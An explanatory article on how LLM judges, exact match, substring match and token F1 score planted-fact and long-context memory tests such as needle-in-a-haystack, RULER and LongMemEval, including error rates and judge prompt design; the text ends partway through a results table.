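# Using large language models as judges of whether a planted fact appears in a model's output

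## What is a planted-fact test, and what does the judge decide?

A planted-fact test checks whether a language model, called the tested model, can find and use a particular piece of information. The tester chooses a fact, puts it somewhere the tested model will read it, asks a question that the fact answers, and looks for the fact in the reply. Because the tester chose the fact, the right answer is already known. Checking the replies is still a lot of work, since one experiment can produce tens of thousands of them, so testers often give that job to a second language model, called the judge.

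In the best-known version, testers put the fact inside a long document. They call the fact the needle and the filler text around it the haystack.

### One test from start to finish

Machlab and Battle (2024), in *LLM In-Context Recall is Prompt Dependent*, tested nine models with three needles, one of which was the sentence "PistachioAI received a patent before its Series A". (A Series A is a start-up's first large round of venture capital.)

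They used essays by the investor Paul Graham as the haystack. They cut the essays to a chosen length, counted in tokens (the word fragments in which a model reads and writes), and inserted the needle at a chosen depth, where 0% is the start of the text and 100% the end. They moved both the cut and the insertion to a sentence break so that the needle would not interrupt a sentence. The result still reads oddly. In one prompt, the needle about PistachioAI and its patent falls between Graham's description of a child's excitement about a story and his discussion of how a project of one's own differs from ordinary work.

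The full prompt consists of an instruction to answer using only the information provided, the haystack with the needle in it, and the question "What did PistachioAI receive before its Series A?" The question repeats nearly every word of the needle, so a model that finds the sentence only has to supply "a patent". The tested model repeated the whole needle in the sample answer that Machlab and Battle print.

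The testers then give the judge, here GPT-4 Turbo, the question, the answer, and the reference, a statement of the planted fact to compare the answer against. The prompt leaves out the essays, so it is short however long the haystack was. The judge returns a verdict, in this study a score from 1 to 5, and the testers enter it in a grid of haystack length against needle depth.

Then they change the length or the depth and repeat the test. Thirty-five lengths and thirty-five depths make 1,225 answers for one model and one needle. For GPT-4 Turbo, Machlab and Battle used only 25 of each to save money. The judge marked 31,275 answers in total. Colouring each cell by its mark turns the grid into a heatmap, and dividing the marks earned by the marks available gives a single recall percentage. On the PistachioAI needle GPT-4 Turbo scored 100%, so every cell had the same colour. Each cell records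 the judge's decision about one answer, so if the judge had wrongly marked one down, the heatmap would have had a spot where the tested model seemed to miss the needle.

### Where the method came from

The procedure comes from the developer Greg Kamradt, who published its code as *Needle In A Haystack* (2023). OpenAI had just given GPT-4 Turbo a context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) of 128,000 tokens, and other researchers had found a few months earlier that models tend to overlook material in the middle of a long input. Kamradt's planted fact, or needle, was the claim that the best thing to do in San Francisco is to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park on a sunny day. He too hid it in Paul Graham's essays.

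On 8 November 2023 he tested GPT-4 Turbo at 15 text lengths and 15 needle depths. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4 Turbo's best new feature doesn't work very well*, recall dropped when the text was longer than 73,000 tokens and the needle lay between 7% and 50% of the way down, but the model recalled a needle at the very start at every length. On 21 November he tested Anthropic's Claude 2.1 on texts of up to 200,000 tokens, using 35 lengths and 35 depths.

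The method used a judge from the beginning. The Decoder reported that Kamradt had another instance of GPT-4 evaluate the answers, and his slides, *LLM Context Length Testing*, list GPT-4 as the evaluator of Claude's output. Kamradt's released package uses the same version of GPT-3.5 as both the tested model and the judge by default, so the model evaluates its own output unless the user changes one of these settings.

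Good models now do well on the plain version of the test. *TimeStampEval* (2025) reports that Claude 2.1 had only 27% recall in early tests of this kind, whereas OpenAI reports 100% for GPT-4.1 at any position in a million tokens. Engineers now use the heatmap mainly to check that running a model with less compute doesn't make it worse at retrieving the fact. In *HISA* (2026), for example, DeepSeek-V3.2 has a near-perfect heatmap from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, while one of the lower-compute methods compared visibly misses planted facts in the middle.

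Testers have responded by making the needle harder to find. *Context Rot* (2025), a report from the retrieval company Chroma, tested 18 models with needles that shared less wording with the question, and added distractors, which are sentences on the same topic that do not answer it. One needle was a college classmate's tip to write every week, and one distractor was a college professor's tip to write every day. Accuracy fell faster as the input grew longer when the needle and question were less alike, and even a single distractor lowered it. Distractors also make the job harder for the GPT-4.1 judge that graded the answers, because an answer based on the professor's tip looks very much like the reference answer.

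Other testers planted several needles at once. Gola (2024), in *Multi Needle in a Haystack*, extended Kamradt's code for LangChain, a company that makes tools for building on language models. Gola planted one, three or ten needles, each a secret ingredient for the perfect pizza. The code puts the first at a chosen depth and spaces the others evenly through the rest of the text, so ten needles starting at 40% sit at 40%, 46%, 52% and so on to 94%. In one run with a text of 24,800 tokens, GPT-4 named only the last four of the ten ingredients in the text.

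An answer that contains four of ten planted facts does not fit a single yes or no. The tester has to ask for ten separate verdicts or decide beforehand how to score four out of ten. Some tests plant several needles but make only one the target. *Reformulating KV Cache Eviction Problem for Long-Context LLM Inference* (2026) has one set-up in which the model must return a particular one of four needles, and another in which it must return all four. When only one is the target, an answer can contain a planted fact and still be wrong, so the reference has to specify which fact counts. Models can also do well on tests with several needles. AnotherWrapper's *OpenAI MRCR v2 8-needle (256K-512K)* (2026) lists Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 at 98.5% in September 2026 on an eight-needle test with inputs of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens.

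### Prompts, conversations and training data

Testers can plant a fact in a long document in the prompt or in a conversation that runs over weeks or months. They use the conversations to test the memory of chat assistants, and the two dominant benchmarks for this are LoCoMo and LongMemEval.

Maharana, Lee and colleagues built LoCoMo in *Evaluating Very Long-Term Conversational Memory of LLM Agents* (2024) from chats between two simulated people. Language models wrote the chats, and human annotators corrected them. The chats average 600 turns and 16,000 tokens over up to 32 sessions. The version in common use has ten conversations, as described in *AMA* (2026), and 1,986 questions. Researchers usually drop the adversarial questions and keep the other 1,540, as *LycheeMemory V2* (2026) does.

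*LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is modeled on the needle test. It hides the evidence for 500 questions in chats between a user and an assistant, which are about 115,000 tokens long in the smaller setting and 1.5 million in the larger. A GPT-4o judge marks the answers because a correct answer can take many forms.

In these benchmarks the reference often differs from the planted sentence. In LongMemEval, one user mentions working 40 hours a week on average and, in a different session, working ten hours more in peak season. The question is how long the user works in a peak week. The reference is 50, which appears in neither planted statement. Wu and colleagues planted no answer to 30 of the questions, and the correct reply to those is that the user never mentioned the matter.

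Planting a fact in a conversation can amount to planting it in the prompt. penfieldlabs (2026), in *We audited LoCoMo*, objects that the smaller LongMemEval histories fit inside a modern context window, so the benchmark tests the window more than memory. That seems right for any system that reads the whole history before answering. The judge still gets a question, a reference and an answer, however the system finds the fact. It also gets these when the tester puts the fact in the model's training data and the model has no text to look it up in when questioned.

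### Whether the fact is there, whether it is true, whether the answer is good

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) gave the practice of using one model to assess another its usual name, "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM means large language model), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They wanted to know which chatbot answers people would prefer, and much of the later research on judges is about quality in that sense. They described three set-ups: the judge compares two answers, scores a single answer, or grades an answer using a reference solution. Planted-fact tests use a reference, but the judge's task is much narrower than assessing quality, since it only decides whether a particular fact appears in the output.

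GPT-4 Turbo scored only 68.2% on the San Francisco needle. Machlab and Battle found that it often answered with the Golden Gate Bridge, Fisherman's Wharf and a ferry to Alcatraz. That may be better travel advice than eating a sandwich in the park, but the judge should still answer no because the planted fact is missing. When Machlab and Battle changed the needle to use an invented town and an invented nature preserve, the model had no travel advice of its own to give, and its score rose to 93.7%.

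A well-known needle can also raise a score. Most models in use today came out after Kamradt's test, so the sandwich sentence may have been in their training data, and they could produce it without finding it in the haystack. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (2026) uses a random string of characters as the needle for this reason. A judge cannot detect recall from training, because the fact appears in the output either way.

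The verdict also doesn't depend on whether the planted fact is true, so it doesn't matter whether a company called PistachioAI exists or holds a patent. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) write that when correctness means agreement with the provided reference, an ideal judge relies on that reference and not on information from its training. A tester who deliberately plants a false statement wants the judge to answer yes whenever that statement appears in the output.

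The judge in a planted-fact test decides whether the output states the planted fact, not how similar two texts are. In *Semantic Needles in Document Haystacks* (2026), the judge does measure similarity. It gets a text with one small change of meaning and scores how well the text preserves the meaning of the original. "PistachioAI received a grant before its Series A" differs from the needle by one word and might score well on such a scale, but it is wrong in a planted-fact test.

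### Four answers and two kinds of error

Take four possible answers to the PistachioAI question:

- Exact: "PistachioAI received a patent before its Series A."
- Paraphrased: "The patent office had approved its invention before the first big investment round."
- Vague: "It had secured some intellectual property."
- Wrong: "It received a government grant."

The exact answer and the paraphrase contain the fact, and the answer about the grant does not. The tester has to decide whether the vague answer counts. Intellectual property could mean a patent or a trademark, and someone who read only this answer could not tell which the company had. If the tester rules that the answer must identify a patent, the vague answer lacks the fact.

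Planting the fact settles what the reference is, but somebody still has to decide which outputs contain it. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, treat the human reading as the truth and assume that people either agree or have a fixed procedure for resolving disagreement.

Now imagine a judge that is strict about wording and generous about vagueness.

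| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Fact is in the answer | Correct acceptance (exact) | Wrong rejection (paraphrased) |
| Fact is not in the answer | Wrong acceptance (vague) | Correct rejection (wrong) |

A wrong acceptance means that the judge finds the fact in an output that lacks it. A wrong rejection means that the judge misses a fact that is there. Two rates describe how often a judge avoids these errors:

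sensitivity = accepted outputs that contain the fact ÷ all outputs that contain the fact

specificity = rejected outputs that lack the fact ÷ all outputs that lack the fact

Both are one half for the imaginary judge. Its total is still correct, with two answers out of four counted as containing the fact, because its errors on the paraphrase and the vague answer cancel out. The score alone doesn't show that half the verdicts were wrong.

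Lee and colleagues write Z = 1 when a response is correct by human judgment and Z = 0 when it is not, and they write Ẑ for the judge's verdict on the same response. Sensitivity is q₁ = Pr(Ẑ = 1 | Z = 1), and specificity is q₀ = Pr(Ẑ = 0 | Z = 0). To explain why a tester needs both numbers, they give the extreme case of a judge that accepts every response. It has a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0, and it gives every tested model a perfect score.

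A single accuracy figure, the share of all verdicts that are right, can hide this. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) compares two judges on 1,000 responses, of which 83 contain the target behaviour. Judge A catches 63 of the 83 and correctly clears 784 of the other 917. Judge B catches only 47 but clears 848. B has the higher accuracy, 90% against 85%, because most of the responses lack the behaviour and B is better at clearing those. Sensitivity and specificity avoid this problem because each is calculated from only one kind of response, so neither depends on how common the behaviour is.

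In needle tests the imbalance is usually the opposite, because a strong model finds the needle nearly every time. If 97 answers in 100 contain the fact, a judge that accepts everything is right 97% of the time. GPT-4 Turbo's PistachioAI grid is even more lopsided, with full marks for all 625 answers. If those marks are correct, every answer contains the fact, so the grid provides no evidence about the judge's specificity. To measure that, a tester has to write answers that lack the fact or collect them from somewhere else.

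## When is a judge needed, and when is matching the text enough?

Every verdict from a judge requires a model call, and some verdicts are wrong. A short program that compares the answer with the reference is cheaper and more predictable, which is why *Knowledge Extraction on Semi-Structured Content* (2025) reports rule-based scores alongside model-based ones. Whether a program is good enough depends mostly on what the tester planted and how freely the tested model can phrase its answer.

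### Three ways to match text

Exact match accepts an answer only if it is identical to the reference. Most programs clean up both texts first, usually with the method from SQuAD, a 2016 reading-comprehension dataset. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) describes this method as converting text to lower case, removing punctuation and articles, and collapsing extra spaces. Even after these steps, the answer "The country is Sweden" does not match the reference "Sweden".

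Substring match accepts any answer that contains the reference, so "The country is Sweden" passes.

Token F1 gives a score between 0 and 1 for the words that the two texts share:

precision = shared words ÷ words in the answer

recall = shared words ÷ words in the reference

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

If the reference is "Sweden" and the model answers "The country is Sweden", one of the answer's four words is in the reference, so precision is 1/4. The answer contains the reference's only word, so recall is 1. F1 is 2 × 0.25 × 1 ÷ 1.25 = 0.40, whereas "Sweden" alone scores 1.00. SQuAD's scoring method removes "the" before comparing, which raises the longer answer's score to 0.50. Two F1 scores are therefore comparable only if the testers cleaned the text in the same way.

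F1 needs a threshold to give a yes or no, and *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (2026) uses it with one. The table applies all three rules to the PistachioAI question, using the SQuAD recipe and "patent" as the reference.

| Answer | Fact present? | Exact match | Substring match | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A patent. | Yes | Accepts | Accepts | 1.00 |
| PistachioAI received a patent before its Series A. | Yes | Rejects | Accepts | 0.29 |
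| The patent office had approved its invention before the first big investment round. | Yes | Rejects | Accepts | 0.17 |
| It received a grant, not a patent. | No | Rejects | Accepts | 0.33 |
| A rival company received the patent. | No | Rejects | Accepts | 0.40 |
| A patent, a trademark or a grant. | No | Rejects | Accepts | 0.40 |

Exact match rejects two correct answers, and substring match accepts three wrong ones. F1 scores all three wrong answers higher than two of the correct ones, so no threshold separates the correct answers from the wrong ones.

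### Wordy answers score badly

In *Exploring Cross-Scenario Generality of Agentic Memory Systems*, Chen, Gu and colleagues (2026) use the Sweden example to explain why they score with a judge. They also tested GPT-4o-mini on LoCoMo, a benchmark of long simulated chats, giving it the full conversation each time and changing only the prompt that asked for the answer. Average F1 was 18.7% with a prompt from an earlier memory system, 36.1% with LoCoMo's own prompt, and 52.9% with a prompt that asked for terse answers.

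Chen and colleagues attribute the whole 34-point gap to wordiness. They report only F1 for the three prompts, so some of the gap could come from a prompt that made the model answer more questions correctly. The gap is large either way. *Where to Look and What to Use* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares 14 set-ups on LoCoMo, all answering with GPT-4o-mini, and the best and worst are less than 15 F1 points apart.

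F1 can also rank systems in the wrong order. In the same comparison, Memory-R1 gets 38.07 from a GPT-4o judge and an F1 of 5.52, while RecurSum gets 22.56 from the judge and an F1 of 9.14. *Memory in the LLM Era* (2026) shows how this happens with a single question, where a correct answer with a lot of extra detail scores lower than an incorrect answer worded more like the reference. Cutting the extra detail makes the correct answer score higher.

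The error is most misleading when the variable being tested also changes the length of the answers. Ross, van der Vegt and colleagues (2026), in *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness*, gave models between one and five documents about invented events and asked for a fact from them. When the documents came from different genres, such as a news story and a blog post, the share of answers that the judge accepted rose with each added document. Exact match and F1 fell because the answers got longer. A tester who looked only at F1 would have concluded that the extra documents made the answers worse. Token recall, the part of F1 that ignores extra words, closely followed the judge's results.

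A strict matching rule can still show the direction of an effect. *On the Tip of the Tongue* tests whether models recall a fact better when given the first token of the answer as a hint. Exact match gave lower scores than the judge, but the hint raised the exact-match score for every model, by 9.5 to 25.6 percentage points.

### Rigid scoring and prompt templates

Many researchers have reported that a model's score changes a lot when the same question is put in a different template, for example with the options numbered instead of lettered. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) asked in *Flaw or Artifact* how much of this change comes from the scoring. They ran seven models on six benchmarks with 12 templates and compared the usual scoring rules with a judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash.

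Their most striking result is for Google's Gemma-2 on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Under the rules, its accuracy ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 0.28, compared with 0.005 under the judge. However, the rule on that benchmark compared the probabilities that the model gave to the answer options, rather than matching text.

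NarrativeQA, which asks for free-form answers about stories, is closer to a planted-fact test. The matching rule there was word-level F1. Hua and colleagues checked whether different templates ranked the models in the same order, using a correlation where 1 means an identical order. The correlation averaged 0.59 with F1 and 0.87 with the judge.

Stable scores are weak evidence on their own, because a judge that accepts everything gives the same score under every template. The human check is more convincing. For each of six pairs of dataset and model, people marked 600 answers, covering 50 questions under all 12 templates. Their majority verdicts were close to the judge's. On 73% of the questions, the model's answers were all right or all wrong under every template. On the other 27%, at least one template changed whether the model got the question right. For GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard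 science questions, that figure was 48%. Rigid scoring therefore seems to explain much of the sensitivity to templates, but some of it is real.

Rules can do as well as a judge if someone puts enough work into them. On the mathematics benchmark MATH, Hua and colleagues used software that simplifies expressions and recognises when two are equal. The correlation between templates was 0.96 with both these rules and the judge.

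### The words are there but the fact is not

Substring match handles wordy answers, but it accepts any answer that contains the right string. Its main errors are accepting answers that deny the fact, attribute it to someone else, or include it in a list of guesses, as the last three answers in the table do. Short references can also match by accident. In the LongMemEval question about working hours, the reference is 50, which also appears in "150 hours".

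How often a model writes the right words with the wrong meaning depends on the haystack. This is unlikely if the haystack holds nothing else on the topic. Chroma made it more likely by planting similar sentences as distractors. The needle was a college classmate's best writing tip. One distractor gave the classmate's worst advice, and another gave a tip that the writer used to think was the best, "but not anymore". A model can easily mix these up and attach the right phrase to the wrong person or time.

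A tester who uses a judge still has to choose a rule for handling a list of guesses. Ross and colleagues told their judge to accept an answer that gives the reference "among a short list of items" and, when in doubt, to accept any answer that contains the reference. On lists, those instructions make the judge behave much like a substring match.

### Choosing needles that a program can check

The simplest way to avoid these problems is to plant something that has only one form. *RULER* (Hsieh, Sun and colleagues, 2024) uses needles such as "One of the special magic numbers for long-context is: 12345". The key and the value can each be a word, a seven-digit number or a UUID (a random 32-digit identifier). A model has almost no chance of guessing a long random value.

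RULER also ends its prompts with the opening words of the answer, so that the model continues with the value instead of refusing or explaining. According to *Voltic* (2026), the scoring program strips the surrounding spaces, replaces control characters, and checks whether the answer contains the reference, ignoring case. When there are several targets, the score is the fraction of them that the answer contains, as *Learning how to Forget* (2026) explains. Researchers still use RULER widely. For example, *Global Importance Estimation for KV Cache Eviction* (2026) reports results on all 13 of its tasks.

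Matching can fail even here. It marks 4,521,903 wrong when the planted number is 4521903, and it gives full credit to a model that lists every magic number in the text. Scores can also depend on whether the keys and values are words, numbers or UUIDs. *MesaNet* (2025) tried all nine combinations, and one of the small models it compares averaged 73.5% on texts of 2,048 tokens, with a standard deviation of 34.7 points between combinations.

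RULER uses the same matching for questions about ordinary facts, where it works less well. *HELM Long Context* (Mai and Attia, 2025) reproduces one such question, which asks in which century musical developments took place in Normandy. The reference answer is "11th", so a model that writes "the eleventh century" is marked wrong.

OpenAI's MRCR hides several replies to the same request in a long conversation, such as six riddles about cars, and asks the model to reproduce a particular one with a random string in front. According to Mai and Attia, a reply without the string scores zero, even if the riddle is perfect, and a standard Python function measures how similar any other reply is to the original text. This scoring uses no judge, but it still gives partial credit to a reply that copies half the riddle.

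NoLiMa makes the needle hard to find while keeping the answer easy to check. In an example from *Tagging-Augmented Generation* (2025), the needle places Yuki next to the Semper Opera House and the question asks which character has been to Dresden. The model has to know that the opera house is in Dresden, but the answer is only a name. A model could name the right character by luck, so *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) requires models to cite the needle as well as answer.

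Other recent tests use a judge despite its drawbacks. *MUDDLE* (2026), a test on long documents with distractors, uses a small OpenAI model as its main scorer because matching understates how often wordy models are correct. It also reports exact match and F1, which anyone can reproduce.

### What gets lost

In *Sequential-NIAH*, Yu, Yin and colleagues (2025) object that passwords, numbers and key-value pairs have no practical meaning, so tests built on them are far from real use. The objection is partly fair, but a hard question can have an answer that is easy to check, as NoLiMa shows. In one RULER task, the model must follow a chain of assignments (X2 = X1, X3 = X2) and list every variable with a given value, and a program can check the list.

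Text matching fails mainly on facts without a fixed wording, such as advice, reasons or the way an event unfolded. Chroma's needle, for example, is advice to write every week. A model might answer "weekly" or "once a week", and a program searching for "every week" would reject both.

Testers who keep sentence needles and avoid a judge tend to write more and more rules. *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval* (2025) gives points for each keyword of the needle in the output and five points for the whole sentence. The needle contained a small grammatical error, which the tested model sometimes corrected, so its output no longer matched the whole sentence. Another rule therefore gives four points for the corrected sentence.

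### Matching first and judging the rest

A tester can let a program handle the clear cases and send the rest to a judge. In the 171,228 answers studied by Ross and colleagues, the judge never rejected an answer that exactly matched the reference. The two methods disagreed on 32.0% of answers, all of which the judge accepted and exact match did not. Accepting exact matches automatically would have avoided a judge call for each one without changing any verdicts.

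Accepting every substring match automatically would let through denials and lists of guesses that contain the fact. Automatic rejection is reasonable only if the fact has a single form. If the needle is a random code, an answer that doesn't contain the code can be rejected without a judge. Advice about writing can be paraphrased, so a missing phrase is only weak evidence that the answer left the advice out. In a mixed scheme, where matching settles the easy cases, the judge gets a harder set of answers, and its error rate on them may be higher than on all answers.

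*ListQA* (2026) divides the work differently for questions whose answer is a list. A program pairs each item in the model's list with the most similar item in the reference list, and a judge decides whether each pair means the same thing. Unpaired items count as wrong. In one example, three of the model's four titles match the four in the reference, so precision, recall and F1 are all 0.75. The judge can accept "championship game" for "title game" and reject an item with similar wording but the wrong year. A test with several needles could use the same method, and wrong guesses would lower the score.

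### Evaluators trained for one test

Another option is to train a model to make only this decision. Sequential-NIAH plants several needles, such as dated events, and asks the tested model to list them, usually in order. Yu and colleagues trained its evaluator from Qwen2.5-32B, a large open model that a laboratory can still run itself.

The evaluator's training data came from correct answers that had been damaged by shuffling the items, removing some, adding others, or both removing and adding items. The right verdict for each answer was therefore already known, and GPT-4o wrote a reason to go with it. The evaluator was trained on 6,000 of these examples and tested on 1,960 more. It was right 99.49% of the time, compared with 96.07% for GPT-4o and 87.09% for Claude 3.5 with the same prompts. The general models had particular trouble with added items. On questions about events in time order,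 GPT-4o accepted about 15% of the answers that contained extra items, and Claude accepted about 22%.

The 99.49% is less impressive than it looks. The test answers were generated the same way as the training answers, so the evaluator had been trained on exactly these kinds of damage and the other two models had not. The correct answers were also built from the reference's own items, so the test barely covers paraphrase, which is the main reason for using a judge. A program that matched items and checked their order might have done nearly as well. Yu and colleagues then used the evaluator to mark real answers from six models, the best of which, Gemini 1.5, scored 63.15%. Those models could word the events in any way, and the 99.49% does not measure how well the evaluator handles such varied wording.

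## What does the judge see, and what does it return?

Most testers use a general-purpose model as the judge, without training it for the task. They control its verdicts through the prompt and a few settings, and small choices in either can change what a score means.

### What goes into the prompt

*Wontopos Tablet 2* (Kim, 2026), a company's report on its own memory product, used GPT-4o to score answers to LongMemEval. GPT-4o was given the usual question, reference and answer, and returned only yes or no. The judge needs the question because many answers are too short to understand without it. For example, "A patent" states the planted fact only when it answers a question about what PistachioAI received.

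A tester can also combine the question and the reference into a single yes-or-no question about the response. *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026) introduces Memora, a memory benchmark in which the judge gets the response and one such question. For the PistachioAI needle, the question could be "Does the response state that PistachioAI received a patent before its Series A?"

The judge also needs the haystack if the tester wants to know whether everything in the answer came from it. *Evaluating Long-Context Question & Answer Systems* calls this faithfulness, or how strictly an answer relies on the source document alone. An answer that contains the planted fact and three claims found nowhere in the haystack passes a presence test but fails a faithfulness test. The drawback is that the judge then has to find things in a long text, which is the same ability the tester is measuring in another model.

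In one example from Machlab and Battle, the judge's not seeing the haystack seems to have affected the score. The San Francisco needle happened to fall just before a sentence that begins "The reason, of course, is OS X" in a haystack of 1,922 tokens. Llama 2 13B answered that the best thing to do is to eat a sandwich and sit in Dolores Park on a sunny day, and gave OS X's beautiful design as the reason. The judge scored this 3 out of 5. The reason looks like nonsense to anyone who hasn't read the haystack, but the model took it from the text. A judge that only had to decide whether the planted fact was present should have accepted the answer, whether or not it saw the haystack.

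### LongMemEval's instructions

The reference for a LongMemEval question can be a fact, a description of a good reply, or an explanation of why there is no answer. Wu and colleagues therefore wrote separate judge instructions for different types of question, but the judge always answers yes or no.

Under the general instruction, the judge accepts a response that contains the correct answer, is equivalent to it, or contains all the intermediate steps needed to reach it. It rejects a response with only part of the required information. For the question about working hours in a peak week, where the reference answer is 50, "You work 40 hours, plus ten more in peak season" would pass because it includes both planted statements, even though it doesn't add the numbers.

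Four types of question have rules of their own:

| Type | Example | What the judge accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Time | How many months have passed since my last museum visit with a friend? (Five) | A number of days, weeks or months that is off by one |
| Updated information | Where did I go on my most recent family trip? (Paris, after an earlier trip to Hawaii) | A response that mentions the old information, as long as it gives the new answer |
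| Preference | Can you suggest accessories for my photography setup? (The user has a Sony camera) | A response that uses the user's information correctly, even if it misses some points in the reference |
| Missing information | How many fish are there in my 30-gallon tank? (The user never mentioned one) | A response that identifies the question as unanswerable |

Wu and colleagues illustrate the rule for time with an answer of 19 days where 18 is correct, a harmless slip. But the rule also covers months, so "six months" would pass on the museum question. Some reference answers include their own tolerance. Chroma prints one that gives six days, with seven also acceptable if the last day is counted. A judge that applied both tolerances literally could accept anything from five to eight days.

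The preference questions are the least like a planted-fact test, because the judge has to decide whether the response made good use of what the user said. Two careful readers could disagree about that.

### When the right answer is that there is no answer

The judge needs to be told whether the text contains the answer to the question it is marking. When Machlab and Battle asked Llama 2 13B about their invented town, Thornfield Hollow, it sometimes replied that the text did not mention the place. This was a miss, because the text did mention it. The same kind of reply would be correct for one of LongMemEval's unanswerable questions.

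LongMemEval has a separate prompt for unanswerable questions, which *LycheeMemory V2* reproduces. It gives the judge an explanation instead of a correct answer, and the judge says yes if the response identifies the question as unanswerable. The response can say that the information is incomplete, or that the text has related information but not what the user asked for. *Fidelity Before Structure* (2026) adapts the prompt for LoCoMo's adversarial questions and adds that the judge should say no if the model asserts a specific answer as fact. Without that addition, a response that notes the user never mentioned a 30-gallon tank but still answers "ten fish" might pass.

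*DeferMem* (2026) uses one prompt for both answerable and unanswerable questions. The reference for an unanswerable question is an empty string, and the judge should then mark an answer correct only if it clearly indicates that the question cannot be answered. This approach is simple, but the judge has to combine the rule for empty references with a general instruction to mark generously. If a software bug deletes the reference for an answerable question, the judge also can't tell that question from an unanswerable one.

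A judge can also work without a reference. In *What Makes Agent Memory Useful for Reliable Unanswerable Question Handling?* (2026), the judge returns 0 if the model answers the question, 1 if it declines or says that the question has no answer, and −1 if it asks for clarification, along with a short reason. One example in the prompt asks how many meals Starbucks serves daily, and the reply "Starbucks does not serve meals" gets a 1 because it points out a mistake in the question. The scoring program then merges 1 and −1, so the final result has only two values, but the researchers can still see how often the model asked for clarification.

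A model that declines every question gets a perfect score on the unanswerable ones, so that score is only meaningful alongside the model's score on answerable questions.

### One fact or several

In Gola's pizza test, the reference is a single sentence that lists all ten secret ingredients. If the judge applied LongMemEval's general instruction, an answer with only four of them would get a no, the same as an answer with none.

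Memora instead breaks each question into atomic criteria, each covering one thing, and puts them to several judges one at a time. An answer with four of ten ingredients would then get four yeses, and the tester would know which four. This takes more calls, though. For a grid of 1,225 answers with ten needles to check in each, a judge needs 1,225 calls to check the needles together and 12,250 to check them separately. Each extra judge checking separately adds another 12,250.

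A single needle can contain several facts. The San Francisco needle mentions a sandwich, a park and a sunny day. The answer "Eat a sandwich in Dolores Park" leaves out the weather, so the tester has to decide whether to count the needle as one fact and mark the answer wrong, or count it as three and give credit for two.

### Nugget judging

For two decades, information retrieval researchers have broken answers into small facts called nuggets. The nuggets for one query make up a nugget bank. *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Dietz, 2026) presents a tool in which people choose the nuggets and a language model only checks whether each response contains them.

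Dietz's running example is about the global demand for avocados. An expert reads anonymised responses in random order, highlights a passage about criminal groups in the Mexican avocado industry, and types a short note on why it matters. A language model turns the passage and the note into a question about how the demand contributed to crime in Mexico, which the expert can edit. The tool then shows which responses match, with a quotation from each and a grade from 1 (only touches on the topic) to 5 (fully covers the nugget). Before adding the nugget to the bank, the expert can fix wording that is too specific to match any response or too general to distinguish good responses from better ones.

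The expert also labels each nugget as something a response must have, should have or should avoid. The final score can be the average grade, the share of wanted nuggets the response covers, or a weighted total that gives more weight to missing "must have" nuggets and matched "avoid" nuggets.

The main advantage is that other people can check the judge's work. Someone who disputes a mark of 3 out of 5 has to reread the whole response and guess what lowered the score. A nugget record might show that the judge found nugget 2 in a particular sentence and did not find nugget 6. The reader can look at that sentence in a few seconds, and a program can confirm that the quotation occurs in the response. Wrong rejections are harder to check because the judge has no sentence to quote, so the reader still has to search the response.

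Planted-fact tests suit this method well because the tester already has the nugget bank. Each needle is a "must have" nugget, and distractors can be "avoid" nuggets. If a model answers Chroma's question with both the classmate's tip to write every week and the professor's tip to write every day, the record would show one wanted match and one unwanted match. A single yes or no would leave out one of them.

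Dietz describes a prototype and gives no figures for how often the judge matches nuggets correctly. Dietz argues that errors are easier to find, which doesn't mean there are fewer of them. Small error rates also add up if an answer must contain every nugget to pass. If a judge recognises each fact that is present 98% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will recognise all ten facts in a perfect answer 82% of the time (0.98¹⁰).

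### Labels and reasons

Many testers ask the judge for a reason as well as a label. In *Event-Centric Memory with Query-Aware Graph Augmentation for Long-Term Conversational Agents* (2026), the judge returns a verdict of "correct" or "incorrect" followed by a brief reason, in JSON, a format that programs can read. The prompt also lists "too vague" among the grounds for marking an answer incorrect, so "It had secured some intellectual property" would fail on the PistachioAI question.

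The order of the verdict and the reason matters because a language model writes from left to right. If the verdict comes first, the reason cannot influence it and can only help people review it later. *Memory Tax* (2026) lets the judge reason first but requires it to end with a JSON label. The reasoning can then affect the verdict, but the reply is longer and harder for a program to read. The order probably matters less for models that reason privately before replying.

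Some testers add a middle label, such as the "partial support" used at TREC, a long-running series of text-retrieval evaluations. The judge can then give vague answers that label, but the tester still has to decide how much it counts toward the score.

### Machlab and Battle's five-point scale

The original needle tests used a numerical scale, and Machlab and Battle's study illustrates its effects. They tested nine models, with context windows ranging from 4,096 tokens (Llama 2 13B) to 128,000 (GPT-4 Turbo). Besides the PistachioAI and San Francisco needles, they used one modeled on the San Francisco sentence, about eating a sandwich in Harmony Glen Nature Preserve in Thornfield Hollow.

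GPT-4 Turbo graded all the answers, including its own. A 5 meant the answer was completely accurate and matched the reference, a 4 that it had minor omissions, and a 3 that it was moderately relevant but contained inaccuracies. A 2 meant it was slightly relevant but did not match the reference, and a 1 that it was unrelated to the reference. The sample prompt contains conflicting instructions, first to respond only with a number and later to begin with a short explanation and then give the rating in double square brackets.

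The recall percentage is points earned divided by points possible, and the lowest grade is 1, so a model that misses the needle every time still gets 20%. If every answer got either a 1 or a 5, and p is the share of answers with a 5, then

score = (5p + 1 × (1 − p)) ÷ 5 = 0.2 + 0.8p

and therefore p = (score − 0.2) ÷ 0.8. The table applies this to four of the models.

| Model | San Francisco score | Share found | Thornfield Hollow score | Share found |
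|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 68.2% | 60.3% | 93.7% | 92.1% |
| Llama 2 13B | 97.4% | 96.8% | 94.1% | 92.6% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 90.5% | 88.1% | 94.8% | 93.5% |
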